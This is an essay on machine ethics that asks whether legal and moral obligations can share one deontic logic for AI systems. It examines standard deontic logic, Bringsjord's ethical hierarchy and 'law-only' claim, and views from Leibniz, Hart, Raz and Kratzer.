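# Whether law and morality can be encoded in one formal framework for AI systems

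## What does it mean to put law or morality into formal logic?

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines whose behaviour respects the norms of the people around them. Dennis and Slavkovik's 2018 survey of the field, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, includes ethical, legal and societal norms. In one long-running approach, researchers write these norms as formulas, and the machine reasons from them using formal logic. Some of these researchers, including Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, also claim that legal and moral obligations obey the same logic, so a system built to reason about right and wrong could reason from the law alone. To judge that claim, a reader needs a notation for obligation and an understanding of what a logic settles and what it leaves open.

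### Why a designer might want a proof

The main reason to put law or morality into formal logic is to establish that software deserves trust. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) see only two ways to do this. Engineers can run the software on test cases, or they can look for a proof that it will behave as expected. Testing is a form of induction, so a program can pass every trial and still do something terrible on the next one. The paper proposes that a robot should perform only those actions it can prove permissible under a code that humans have chosen, with the proof explained in ordinary English so that an overseer can follow it.

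The same worry arises about law. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and should refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for want them. A designer who has to demonstrate this compliance faces the same choice between testing many cases and proving it.

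Not every machine needs to reason about ethics. Dennis and Slavkovik distinguish implicitly ethical agents, whose designers settle the moral questions in advance, from explicitly ethical agents, which make moral judgements while they run. They think implicitly ethical agents are clearly better where they are sufficient, because designers can evaluate the agents' choices during construction. Using an explicitly ethical agent is justified when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for that.

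A proof shows only that if the machine has the right norms and a correct description of its situation, its conclusion follows. Dennis and Slavkovik describe an agent that chooses among emergency plans. To check it, its developers replaced the planner with a component that generated random plans, each labelled with the ethical concerns it would violate. A verification program then confirmed that the agent picked a plan only when every alternative carried a label for something more serious. The check did not test whether the labels were correct. In another project, researchers modelled a robot on a five-by-five grid and computed the probability that it would rescue a person. The computed probabilities differed greatly from the experimental ones, largely because the modelled environment differed from the one in the experiments.

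### The operators and standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In *Deontic Logic*, McNamara finds this usual definition too narrow because it leaves out acts beyond the call of duty and legal notions such as powers and immunities. Obligation, permission and prohibition are still the core of the subject, though.

Only one of them has to be basic. Let p stand for any statement, say "the driver stops", and let O p mean "it is obligatory that p". With the sign ¬ for "not", the other two come for free:

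- P p, "it is permissible that p", means ¬O¬p. The driver may stop if she has no obligation not to stop.
- F p, "it is forbidden that p", means O¬p. Stopping is forbidden if she has an obligation not to stop.

A statement is optional when neither it nor its negation is obligatory. Starting from O is a convenience, because a logician could equally start from P and define O p as ¬P¬p.

The pattern comes from the older logic of necessity and possibility, in which "possibly p" means "not necessarily not p". Whatever is necessary is true, but people often break obligations, so a logic of obligation should not let anyone infer p from O p. But Ernst Mally's pioneering 1926 system made "p ought to be the case" and "p is the case" provably equivalent, which McNamara calls plainly self-defeating for a deontic logic.

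Georg Henrik von Wright began the subject in earnest in 1951, and a later, tidier version of his system, called standard deontic logic (SDL), became the benchmark. SDL consists of ordinary propositional logic, a rule that every logical theorem is obligatory, and two more important principles. Logicians accept the rule mainly for technical convenience. The arrow means "if … then".

K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)

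D: O p → ¬O¬p

Under axiom K, if A is obligatory and it is obligatory that A implies B, then B is obligatory. Suppose it ought to be that a driver stops after a collision, and it ought to be that if she stops, she gives her name. Then it ought to be that she gives her name.

Since F p is another way of writing O¬p, D means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. It also means that whatever is obligatory is permissible, because P p is defined as ¬O¬p. But two promises that turn out to clash seem to create conflicting obligations, and McNamara treats the acceptance or rejection of D as one of the most fundamental divisions among deontic systems. Bringsjord and colleagues were therefore too quick to call D, in general, intuitively self-evident in their 2006 paper. SDL also has other problems, notably with duties that arise because someone has already broken a duty.

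### Reading obligation through ideal worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard account of what makes a formula such as O p true. The account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to any given world, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory in the given world happens. In the given world, p is obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none.

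An example with three worlds shows how this works. A man has borrowed a friend's electric car and has a duty to return it by noon. In the actual world, A, he keeps it. In B, he returns it with a full battery, and in C, he returns it without recharging it.

| World | Car back by noon | Battery full | Acceptable from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |

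(To complete the model, let B and C also be the acceptable worlds from B and from C.) The car is back by noon in both B and C, so returning it by noon is obligatory at A, even though it doesn't happen there. The car is kept past noon in neither B nor C, so keeping it past noon is forbidden. The battery is full in B but not in C, so a full charge is optional.

Both principles follow from this picture. K holds because if p is true in every acceptable world, and "if p then q" is too, then q must be true in every one of them. D holds because SDL requires every world to have at least one acceptable world. If no world were acceptable from A, "the car is back" and "the car is not back" would both be trivially true in every acceptable world, and the borrower would have two contradictory obligations. The requirement amounts to assuming that a person can always meet all their obligations at once.

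Logicians often call these worlds "ideal", but McNamara warns that the word can mislead. The model only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, so World C may be fairly bad even though it contains no violations.

The model doesn't specify which norms are being violated, but a related approach includes them explicitly. In the 1950s Stig Kanger added to the logic of necessity a constant, d, meaning "all the relevant normative demands are met". An act is then obligatory if those demands can't all be met without it. O expresses legal obligation if the relevant demands are those of the traffic code, and moral obligation if they are those of Kant's ethics. Alan Ross Anderson reached practically the same system using a constant that at first meant something like "there is a liability to sanction", which sounds more like law than morality. The formulas behave alike on either reading, which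 is encouraging for anyone who wants one logic for both domains, but this doesn't show that legal and moral obligation are the same kind of thing.

### A logic is not a code

A logic, then, is a formal language together with rules of inference. A code is a particular set of norms that someone writes down in that language. Here is a legal rule of a familiar sort and a moral rule, in the same notation:

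collision → O stop

promise → O keep

The first formula means that if there has been a collision, it is obligatory that the driver stops. The second means that if there has been a promise, it is obligatory that the promiser keeps it. The same elementary rule of inference yields O stop when we add the fact of a collision and O keep when we add the fact of a promise, even though a legislature enacted the first rule and nobody in particular enacted the second.

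Bringsjord and colleagues clearly separate the logic from the ethical code in their method, though they blur the distinction when they define a deontic logic as a logic that formalises an ethical code. They begin with a code, which might be utilitarian, Kantian or a blend, and express no preference among such theories. They then translate it into a chosen logic and add two more sets of formulas. One contains general truths about time, events and the like, with no ethical content, and the other contains facts about the particular place, such as the floor plan of a hospital.

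Their worked example shows how much robots' behavior depends on the ethical code they are given. Two robots have the night shift in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. The other could delay a second patient's expensive pain medication to save the hospital money. The researchers compare four codes. A harsh utilitarian code requires the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also requires the second robot to delay the medication. A milder code forbids the delay but contains nothing about life support, and its extended version forbids both acts. All four use the same logic, which is somewhat richer than SDL because its obligations attach to particular agents. Assuming that the robots do what they are obligated to do, the researchers find that only the extended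 mild code entails the best outcome, in which both patients get their care.

So the logic can formalize a code that kills a patient as easily as one that protects her, and humans must choose between them. Bringsjord and his co-authors accept this and add that the method is impotent where humans cannot formulate a code at all. In the later *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) treat notions such as obligatory, permissible and forbidden as invariants across all ethical theories, with each theory regulating how they apply. This claim is about rival moralities, so extending it to law takes a further step.

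### Which rules count as law

Anyone who writes a moral code for a machine has to decide which morality to use. Writing a legal code seems easier, because the writer can look up the positive law, which is the law enacted or recognised in a particular jurisdiction, whatever its merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* lists the usual forms of positive law as norms made by a legislator, common law and case law.

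Philosophers disagree about whether that is all there is to law. Legal positivism holds that what the law is depends on social facts, so an unjust rule can be valid law. The English jurist John Austin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, wrote, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Natural law theories hold that law is necessarily tied to moral standards. Their old slogan was that an unjust law is no law at all. According to the encyclopedia's *The Nature of Law* (2001), leading natural law theorists now mostly make the subtler claim that whole legal systems are better or worse as legal systems depending on how far they meet moral requirements.

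If the old slogan were true, someone encoding the law would have to settle a moral question before she could enter a statute in the database. Under positivism, she generally would not have to, and entering the statute would not imply that she or the machine should obey it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no legal positivist argues that a rule's validity within a legal system shows that people ought to follow it.

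### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that law and morality can go in one framework can mean at least three things. The *shared-logic claim* is that the same formal language and rules of inference work for both legal and moral obligations. The *containment claim* is that every legal obligation is also a moral obligation, even if only a weak one that other considerations can outweigh. The *single-procedure claim* is that a machine should use one procedure, which takes both law and morality into account, to decide what to do.

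Suppose a statute requires innkeepers to report to the police any guest who belongs to a persecuted religion. Let r stand for "the innkeeper reports the guest". Write L for "the law makes it obligatory that" and M for "morality makes it obligatory that", and let each operator obey K and D. The law gives L r, and morality, on any decent view, gives M¬r. These formulas are consistent, so law and morality can share a logic here even though they impose opposite obligations. D rules out L r together with L¬r, and M r together with M¬r, but it doesn't restrict combinations of L and M. In terms of worlds, the innkeeper reports in all the legally acceptable ones and in none of the morally acceptable ones.

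M¬r and D together imply that the innkeeper has no moral obligation to report in SDL's all-or-nothing sense, but the containment claim requires only a weak duty, which SDL cannot express. Logic alone therefore can't refute the claim, but a view about the moral force of law can. The English legal positivist H. L. A. Hart thought that law may create a duty to obey, but that fairness limits this duty, so unfair or pointless laws create none. If Hart is right, the statute gives the innkeeper a legal obligation but no moral obligation of any strength. Joseph Raz went further and denied that there is even a provisional duty to obey the law in a just state.

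Someone can accept the shared-logic claim and still reject the single-procedure claim. Suppose the inn's booking software derives L r and M¬r, shows both results to the innkeeper and stops. It has used the same logic for both codes without deciding between them, and many people would think this is the right design. Now suppose the owner wants the software to act on its own, and a programmer merges the two codes by replacing L and M with a single O. The database now contains O r and O¬r. D makes these contradictory, and in classical logic any formula follows from a contradiction, including obligations found in neither code. To get a usable verdict, the programmer has to add a rule about which code gives way, and neither K nor D supplies one.

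## How does the argument for one framework run?

A programmer who merges a legal code with a moral one has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. In a short paper, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) describe legal obligations as the weakest kind of moral obligation, which seems to provide a ranking that would help. They propose software that reasons about ethics and locks a gun when someone is about to commit murder with it. They expect readers to ask why the software shouldn't just follow the law, since mass shootings are already illegal. Their one-paragraph answer, under the heading "Why Not Legally Correct AIs Instead?", contains most of the argument for one framework.

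### The objection and the two replies

One of their replies is that anybody who wants a machine that follows only the law can already have one. It goes roughly like this:

1. Legal obligations and prohibitions are the weakest kind of moral obligations and prohibitions.
2. They come just before ethical obligations, and connect to them, in a ranking of actions that Bringsjord calls the ethical hierarchy (EH).
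3. So there is no sharp break between the legal and the moral, and the underlying logic is "seamless across the two spheres".
4. So all of the group's formalisms and technology can run in a "law-only" manner.

They credit the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz with the framework behind steps 1 to 3, and say that much of their work on deontic logic conforms to it. They call step 4 "provably the case" and, for the theorems, cite Bringsjord's chapter on the hierarchy.

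Their other reply is that they want AI systems to act ethically even where local laws are "wildly divergent from standard Occidental ethical theories".

Only this bad-law reply answers the objector's question of why the designers don't stop at legality. The law-only reply, that the system could stop there, doesn't explain why they go further. It is more of a reassurance that a customer who cares only about legality loses nothing by buying the more general system.

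### How little the conclusion needs

Steps 1 and 2 state the containment claim, and step 3 derives the shared-logic claim from it. The inference is valid. If every legal obligation is a moral obligation, and every moral obligation obeys certain rules of inference, then every legal obligation obeys those rules too.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that moral obligations of every strength obey the same rules. Axiom D says that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. This is plausible for what a person ought to do after weighing everything, but much less plausible for weak duties, which often conflict. Someone can have some duty to be at a meeting at nine and some duty to be helping a stranded neighbour at nine. If legal obligations are weak moral obligations, they belong to the class for which D is least plausible. The containment claim is meant to support a single uniform logic,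 but it is a reason to expect that legal obligations need different rules from all-things-considered moral ones.

There is a better route to step 4, and it doesn't use containment at all. Call the three sets of formulas in the 2006 method of Bringsjord and colleagues Φ_C (the code), Ω (the general truths) and Φ_D (the local facts). With ∪ for pooling and ⊢ for "proves", the robot's test for an act is

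Φ_C ∪ Ω ∪ Φ_D ⊢ P(act)

The researchers want two guarantees from this. Robots should perform only permissible actions, and they should perform all the relevant obligatory ones, subject to ties and conflicts among the actions available. Neither guarantee depends on where the code came from. A designer can take out Φ_C, put in formulas for a traffic statute, and leave everything else alone:

Φ_traffic ∪ Ω ∪ Φ_D ⊢ P(act)

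The machine now draws conclusions about what traffic law permits, and nobody has had to show that traffic law has any moral force.

The same substitution works for codes that have nothing to do with morality. In bridge, a player who holds a card of the suit led must play one, which a programmer could write as "holds a card of the suit → O follow suit". A program that plays all four hands against itself can reason from this rule. Its obligation to follow suit does not seem to be even a very weak moral obligation, because breaking the rule in that game wrongs nobody.

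This route assumes that the logic's language is rich enough to state the statute and that its rules of inference suit legal reasoning, including its exceptions and powers. Either assumption could be false. Both concern the shared-logic claim, and knowing whether law is a branch of morality wouldn't settle either.

### From three categories to seven

The containment claim still deserves attention because the group assigns legal obligation a specific position in the hierarchy EH. The hierarchy began as a response to an older scheme with three categories: forbidden, morally neutral and obligatory. In their lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) call this scheme the 19th-century triad.

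The triad has no good place for a woman who runs into a burning building to save a stranger. She was neither obliged nor forbidden to go in, so her act counts as neutral. The British philosopher J. O. Urmson made this objection in "Saints and Heroes" (1958), and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm developed a fuller classification in "Supererogation and Offence" (1963). Chisholm defines supererogation as doing something good that one has no obligation to do. Its counterpart, offence, is doing something bad that is not forbidden, as with many small discourtesies.

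SDL can't tell these apart. The rescue, the discourtesy and the choice of socks in the morning all come out as equally optional.

A logic that does better needs more operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, using the example of a person who has to contact someone on a matter of business. She can do it by email, by telephone or in person. Emailing is the least she can acceptably do, and going in person is what morality recommends. Let PE p mean that p is permissible, MI p that doing the minimum involves p, and MA p that doing the maximum involves p. Two definitions follow, with ∧ for "and":

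SU p = PE p ∧ MI ¬p (p is supererogatory)

PS p = PE p ∧ MA ¬p (p is permissibly suboptimal)

Going in person is supererogatory, because it is permissible and doing the minimum involves not doing it. Emailing is permissibly suboptimal, because it is permissible and doing the maximum involves not doing it. Telephoning is both. Wearing black socks is neither, since she can wear them or not whether she does the minimum or the maximum. Even these operators don't capture Chisholm's offences, because there is nothing bad about sending the email.

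Bringsjord writes in the slides that some soul-searching brought him round to Chisholm's view that three categories are not enough. His hierarchy has seven. The slides label the levels without defining them, but everyday examples might be these, from the top down:

| Level | Grouping in the slides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heroic | Supererogatory | Entering a burning building to save a stranger |
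| Civil | Supererogatory | Wishing a shop assistant a nice day |
| Obligatory | 19th-century triad | Keeping a promise |
| Morally neutral | 19th-century triad | Choosing black socks |
| Forbidden | 19th-century triad | Stealing a neighbour's car |
| Uncivil | "Subererogatory" | Ignoring a colleague's greeting |
| Deviltry | "Subererogatory" | Tormenting someone for fun |

Moving up the scale means going further beyond what duty requires, not doing something more important. Wishing someone a nice day ranks above keeping a promise, although breaking the promise is much worse than forgetting the pleasantry.

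The bottom of the scale is harder to make sense of. Uncivil acts lie beyond forbidden ones, but a snub isn't worse than a theft. Deviltry is surely forbidden, though on Chisholm's account an offence is not. So the lower half of the scale doesn't really mirror the upper half.

This could matter in software. In the gun paper, Bringsjord and colleagues use EH to formalise the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about when a person may do something that has both good and bad effects. One of its conditions is that the act isn't forbidden, which they formalise as the act being neutral or higher in the hierarchy. If Chisholm is right about offences, an uncivil act isn't forbidden but ranks below neutral, so it meets the original condition and fails the formalised one.

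The slides also demonstrate the heroic level. A small humanoid robot stands on a table while a toy self-driving car heads for a doll of Bert, the Sesame Street character. The robot knows that the payoff is above a certain threshold if it dives and below it if it doesn't, and that it has no obligation to dive. The software infers that diving is supererogatory in the second, higher degree. It then infers that the robot intends to dive, and that it dives.

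So this robot performs the heroic act as reliably as it would perform a duty. The label marks the act as beyond obligation but does not change the robot's behaviour, whereas a human rescuer could have stayed on the table without doing wrong. Bringsjord does allow the level to depend on who is acting. In a note to his chapter on the hierarchy, he classes an imaginary robot's rescue as supererogatory in the lower degree, though he would put the same rescue by a human in the higher degree, for reasons to do with consciousness.

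### Where the law fits

None of the seven levels is legal. Bringsjord and Giancola instead include law in a recipe for building machines that behave morally. The engineer picks one or more theories, which can be ethical theories such as utilitarianism or theories of law such as natural law and Confucian law. She then picks particular ethical or legal codes, runs them "through EH", formalises and automates the result, and builds it into the robot's operating system. The recipe treats law as the shared-logic claim suggests, as one more thing to write in the notation, and it doesn't commit anyone to containment.

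The 2021 paper, by contrast, gives legal obligation its own position just before ethical obligation, presumably somewhere between neutral and obligatory. The two accounts could be compatible if the software takes in a statute and places whatever it requires a little below the obligatory level, unless morality requires it too. But the software would then need a way to handle a statute that requires something wicked. The innkeeper's report on her persecuted guest would rank above neutral because the law requires it and below neutral because morality forbids it, and a ranking can't put one action in both places.

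A deeper difficulty is what determines an action's position in EH. In his notes to the chapter, Bringsjord says that the next-to-last ground for classifying actions is intrinsic value, the goodness or badness that something has in itself, and that the last ground is God. Following Chisholm and Leibniz, he adds that a deontic logic will be incomplete unless it rests on a formal account of intrinsic value.

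Positive law doesn't seem to work this way. Suppose a parliament moves the deadline for tax returns from January to March. A return filed in February used to be late and now isn't, but the intrinsic value of filing in February is presumably the same as before. The difference comes from a social fact about what the parliament did. A defender of EH could say that enactment matters indirectly, since people who ignore deadlines make it harder to run a state that benefits everyone. That may well be right, but the benefit varies from one law to another, and some laws do more harm than good, so this defence would put legal obligations on different rungs of the hierarchy instead of all on one.

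### What a proof would have to prove

The gun paper's claim that law-only use is provable rests entirely on a citation. Bringsjord and colleagues state no theorem and give no proof, so readers can't check the claim from the paper alone. The chapter they cite is in *A world with robots* (2017), the proceedings of the International Conference on Robot Ethics, held in Lisbon in October 2015.

The chapter is an odd one to cite in support of a law-only machine. In the abstract, Bringsjord calls an emphasis on legal obligation for robots "inadequate", though "not unwise at the moment". He also calls the vast majority of current deontic logics morally inexpressive. He is concerned about the missing upper levels, because a robot that only meets its obligations will never do anything courteous or heroic. In a note, he cites the American Rangers who fought at Pointe du Hoc in 1944 and argues that defeating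 Hitler required supererogation. None of this contradicts the law-only reply, since a mode of operation can be both available and inadequate. But this complaint differs from the one about bad local laws, because a robot that followed only the law would fall short of EH even in a country with excellent laws.

The most obvious result that a theorem about law-only use could establish is close to trivial. If "provably" means only that the same rules of inference apply whoever wrote the premises, the claim is true of practically any deontic logic.

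A more useful theorem would show that the extra operators, which a logic for the whole hierarchy needs to represent civil and heroic acts, can't affect a lawyer's results. It would prove that the logic for EH is a *conservative extension* of an ordinary logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, meaning that it proves nothing new in the ordinary logic's vocabulary. Then, if the premises are all statutes written in that vocabulary, the larger system would derive only obligations that the ordinary logic also derives. Without such a guarantee, some rule connecting heroism with duty might produce an obligation that no statute imposes. The theorem would therefore give substance to the promise that the technology works on law alone.

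Logic can't prove the containment claim without help. With L for legal and M for moral obligation, the claim in its simplest form is

L p → M p

Since L and M are separate operators, nothing in the rules for either one connects them. A designer can make this formula provable by adding it as an axiom, but then she has assumed the connection, not derived it. M also has to stand for a weak kind of obligation here, or the innkeeper's case would become contradictory. So Bringsjord's theorems can support law-only use as a matter of logic, but they can't show that legal duties are moral duties unless they assume a connection between the two.

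### Leibniz and the good person

The philosophical support for containment is supposed to come from Leibniz, who had a doctorate in law and worked on its foundations throughout his life. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues had already described their work as in the spirit of his dream of a universal moral calculus, in which two philosophers who disagreed would sit down at their abacuses and calculate the answer.

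Leibniz made a more precise contribution to deontic logic itself in the *Elements of Natural Law*, drafts from about 1670, where he defined the basic notions of right and obligation by what is possible or necessary for a good person. The permitted is what a good person can do, the forbidden is what a good person can't do, and the obligatory is what a good person can't fail to do. "Can" here refers to character, not physical ability. A good person is physically able to betray a friend, but someone who did so wouldn't be acting as a good person.

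In modern notation, let g mean "the agent acts as a good person", and write □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Leibniz's definitions become:

O p = □(g → p)

P p = ◇(g ∧ p)

F p = ¬◇(g ∧ p)

The familiar principles then follow from the logic of necessity. K holds because if a good person necessarily does p, and necessarily does q if she does p, then she necessarily does q. If a good person necessarily does p and also necessarily refrains from p, then nobody can be a good person, so D holds as long as g is possible. For Leibniz, then, assuming that obligations never conflict is just assuming that being good is possible.

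Leibniz's definitions have the same form as Kanger's construction, with the good person in place of Kanger's constant d. Kanger left open which code the demands came from, but Leibniz's legal concepts were moral from the beginning. He called the permitted, the forbidden and the obligatory "modalities of law", but he defined all of them through the good person, whom he described as someone who loves everybody as far as reason allows.

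Leibniz treated legal obligation as a kind of moral obligation. The Latin word he used, *ius*, helps to explain this, because it means both right, in the sense of what is just, and law, in the sense of a body of legal doctrine. English speakers are likely to think of statutes when they read his claim, but he may not have meant statutes.

### Strict right and statute

The idea that legal obligations sit at the bottom of a moral scale probably comes from a later work by Leibniz, the *Codex Iuris Gentium* (1693). This collection of treaties and other state documents has a preface that distinguishes three degrees of right.

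Strict right is the lowest of Leibniz's three degrees of right, and it forbids people to injure one another. A violation gives the victim grounds for legal action within a state, or for war where no state governs the parties. Equity is the next degree and requires people to give everyone their due. It includes duties of gratitude and charity that the beneficiary usually can't enforce in court. Piety is the highest degree and requires people to live honourably. Leibniz based it on God's government of the world and the immortality of the soul, which give a person reason to act well even where virtue goes unrewarded in this life.

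Leibniz's scheme gives Bringsjord's group some support, because it places strict right, equity and piety on a single scale of moral demands, without a sharp break. Strict right, the part most closely connected with courts, is at the bottom. It is also fair to call it the "weakest" in one sense, since Leibniz held in an earlier work on the teaching of law, from 1667, that a higher degree prevails when it conflicts with a lower one. In another sense strict right is the strongest of the three, because it is the only one a wronged person may enforce.

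Strict right, however, is a degree of natural right, not positive law, and it binds even people who have no legislature. Murder would violate it on an island without a government. After the three degrees, the preface describes a separate category, voluntary right, which arises from custom or from the command of a superior. This category includes the civil law of a state, such as a deadline for tax returns or a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Neither example can be derived from the principle that people shouldn't injure one another, at least until some authority or custom has settled the matter.

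Leibniz was even more explicit in the *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, written in about 1702 or 1703. He argued against the view that justice is whatever the powerful decide, and he blamed the mistake on a confusion between right and law. He held that law can be unjust but that unjust right is a contradiction. Those in power make and enforce the laws, and a ruler who lacks wisdom or good will can make very bad ones.

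That is a fairly hard break between positive law and morality, and he drew it himself, although his framework is supposedly seamless. The framework is continuous from strict right up through equity to piety, but it doesn't extend down to every valid statute.

Murder violates both strict right, the lowest of Leibniz's degrees of right, and the criminal law of practically every country, so gun laws better illustrate how the two can differ. Suppose one jurisdiction allows magazines of up to ten rounds and its neighbour allows fifteen. A man who drives across the border with a twelve-round magazine may be committing an offence on one side but not the other, although strict right is the same on both. A law-only machine has to know which side it is on, and it can't work that out from strict right.

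One could try to repair the argument by saying that a good person obeys the law. She usually does, since the state's laws let people live together safely and plan their lives. On Leibniz's definitions, a legal requirement p is then a moral obligation whenever □(g → p) holds, that is, whenever a good person would have to comply. This is plausible for the tax deadline and the magazine limit, but false for the statute about persecuted guests, because a good innkeeper wouldn't make the report. So Leibniz's account of obligation supports containment only for laws that a good person would follow. Anyone using this restricted version has to make a moral judgement about each doubtful law before adding it to the framework, which law-only mode was supposed to make unnecessary.

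### Bad laws and the bottom rung

The group's argument for a seamless logic begins by treating every legal obligation as a moral obligation of the weakest kind. This seems awkward beside the group's claim that its machines must remain ethical where local law departs wildly from ethics. If every legal obligation is a moral one, without exception, the innkeeper has a genuine, though slight, moral duty to report her guest. A machine that refuses to help her do so is then overriding a moral duty that most people would say she never had.

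This is consistent, because someone could hold that even wicked laws create slight duties, which ethical duties always override. The position of legal obligation in EH suggests something like this, if position is meant to settle conflicts at all. But always ranking law below ethics gives bad results in ordinary cases. A self-driving car might be at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, when its owner has promised to be home by three and the car can detect that crossing would endanger nobody. The promise creates a minor ethical obligation and the light a legal one, so on a strict ranking the car should drive through. Bringsjord has discussed a much easier case, in which a self-driving car saves a pedestrian by nudging another car off course, and he accepts that meeting an ethical obligation can mean breaking a traffic law. That seems right when a life is at stake, but it doesn't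 follow that a promise to be home by three should also override the law.

The group could answer that some legal obligations are stronger than others, and that obeying traffic lights matters more than keeping a minor promise. That would be sensible, but the group would have to give up its claim that legal obligations as such are the weakest kind.

Dropping containment avoids these problems and makes the two replies consistent. The same software can reason from a statute or from a moral code, and the group prefers a moral code because statutes can be wicked. Law-only mode still works because it needs only the shared logic.

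The group would still have to defend its choice of moral code. Bringsjord and colleagues took no side among ethical theories in 2006, but the bad-law reply measures local laws against standard Western theories, a contestable preference for a machine that might operate anywhere. Designers who started from a Confucian code could use the same logic, prover and hierarchy and produce a different list of laws that their machines ought to disregard.

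## Are legal and moral obligations the same kind of obligation?

Law-only mode doesn't need the containment claim, but the claim might still be true, and legal philosophers have long argued about versions of it. It raises the questions of whether "obligation" means the same thing in law as in morals, and whether a legal obligation, just by being one, gives a person any real reason to act. Joseph Raz answered yes to the first and no to the second, so people can agree about the meaning and still disagree about the containment claim.

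### Hart, Raz and the lawyer's advice

Suppose the innkeeper asks a lawyer about the statute on persecuted guests. The lawyer detests the statute, but he tells her, "You have a legal obligation to report your guest." He isn't recommending that she report the guest. He also isn't just predicting what the police will do, because he would give the same answer if he knew the police never checked.

In *Essays on Bentham* (1982), Hart argued that lawyers use a concept of obligation specific to law. Hershovitz (2015) explains in *The End of Jurisprudence* that Hart thought this concept was normative but not moral. On this view, someone has a legal obligation, roughly, when legal rules entitle others to demand an act from her. A judge can apply those rules out of habit, or for the salary, without believing that they bind anyone morally.

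Raz thought that law and morals share one concept of obligation. On his view, a statement about legal obligation is a statement about moral obligation made from the law's point of view. People often talk from a point of view they don't hold. In Raz's example, a man tells his vegetarian friend that he shouldn't eat a dish because it contains meat, though the man himself sees nothing wrong with eating it. The innkeeper's lawyer can likewise use "obligation" in its ordinary moral sense without endorsing the law's point of view.

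Views like Raz's avoid a problem that Hershovitz connects with David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Hart seems to do this when he derives what the innkeeper legally ought to do from facts about how officials behave. If the lawyer is only describing the law's point of view, he is making a factual claim, as he would be if he told the innkeeper what her grandmother thinks she ought to do. But a legal system doesn't have opinions in the way a grandmother does, so a defender of Raz has to explain how thousands of statutes, judgments and official habits form a single point of view.

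As before, L r means that the innkeeper has a legal obligation to report, and M r means that she has a moral one. Raz reads L r as something like "according to the law, M r". That doesn't imply M r, because the law could be wrong about her moral obligations. Logicians call such a statement a *normative proposition*. It is true or false of a particular code, and a person can assert it without endorsing the code.

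Raz would reject the claim that legal duties are the weakest moral duties. From the law's point of view, the duty to report may be grave and carry a prison sentence, but it may have no moral weight. Hart would reject the claim because he thought legal obligation wasn't a kind of moral obligation, so it has no place on a moral scale, although people may have separate moral reasons to do what the law requires.

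### One meaning, many standards

Linguistics gives some support to the idea of a common meaning. The linguist Angelika Kratzer has argued since the 1970s that English has a single "must", and that context determines whether it is meant legally, morally or practically. Speakers can make this explicit with a phrase such as "in view of what the law provides", but they usually leave the listener to infer it.

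In the developed version of her account, which also covers "ought", the context supplies two things. One is a set of relevant circumstances, which determines the possible worlds under consideration. The other is a standard, which amounts to a list of demands and ranks those worlds. World v is at least as good as world u if v meets every demand that u meets. Leaving aside some complications about infinite rankings, the rule is then:

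"must p" is true if p holds in all the best worlds that fit the circumstances.

In the innkeeper's case, the guest has checked in and belongs to the persecuted religion. The innkeeper reports him in some of the worlds that fit these facts and keeps quiet in others. "She must report him" is true if the standard is the statute, because the best of these worlds are ones in which she reports him, and false if the standard is morality, because the best are then ones in which she doesn't. So a lawyer and a priest can give her opposite advice without contradicting each other or using "must" in a special sense.

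Kratzer's account of "must" looks like the shared-logic claim, since the rule for evaluating the word stays the same while the standard varies, just as a programmer can keep the logic and swap the code. But the account also covers "the dough must rest for an hour" and "the last bus must have left by now". Recipes don't impose even weak moral duties, so a shared meaning isn't enough to make law part of morality.

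Hart could accept all this. Kratzer's theory is mainly about words like "must" and "ought", and a theory of these words doesn't settle what the noun "obligation" means. For example, bakers say that dough ought to rest, but not that it has an obligation to.

### Chess, etiquette and authority

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of normativity. A standard has *formal normativity* if people can comply with it or break it, so any rule has it, however silly. A standard has *authoritative normativity* if it gives people genuine reasons to comply.

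The British philosopher Philippa Foot used etiquette to make a similar point in 1972. According to an old rule, an invitation written in the third person should get a reply in the third person. The rule still applies to a man who thinks it is nonsense, and a chatty reply from him is still bad etiquette, but he may have no reason to follow the rule.

Greenberg (2016), in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, makes a related distinction between genuine obligations and "paper" obligations. A sociologist who reports that Jews are obligated not to eat meat with milk is describing a paper obligation. She means that Judaism recognises the obligation, and she takes no position on whether anybody really has it. Greenberg insists that a mere paper obligation isn't an obligation at all.

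Chess is a better test than etiquette because the same rule can have authority in one setting but not in another. World Chess Federation rules require players to make each move with only one hand. Hershovitz imagines a player who absent-mindedly picks up a pawn with her left hand and puts it down with her right. In a federation tournament, she has broken a rule she was obligated to follow, partly because she chose to enter knowing which rules applied. In a casual game with a friend, she has still not done what the rule describes, but it doesn't matter.

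The rule's wording is the same in both games, and so is the reasoning that applies it to her move, so neither can be the source of the rule's authority in the tournament. Part of that authority comes from her decision to take part rather than from the word "must".

Bringsjord's group can't cite software that handles statutes well as evidence for containment, because the same software would handle the casual game's one-hand rule just as well.

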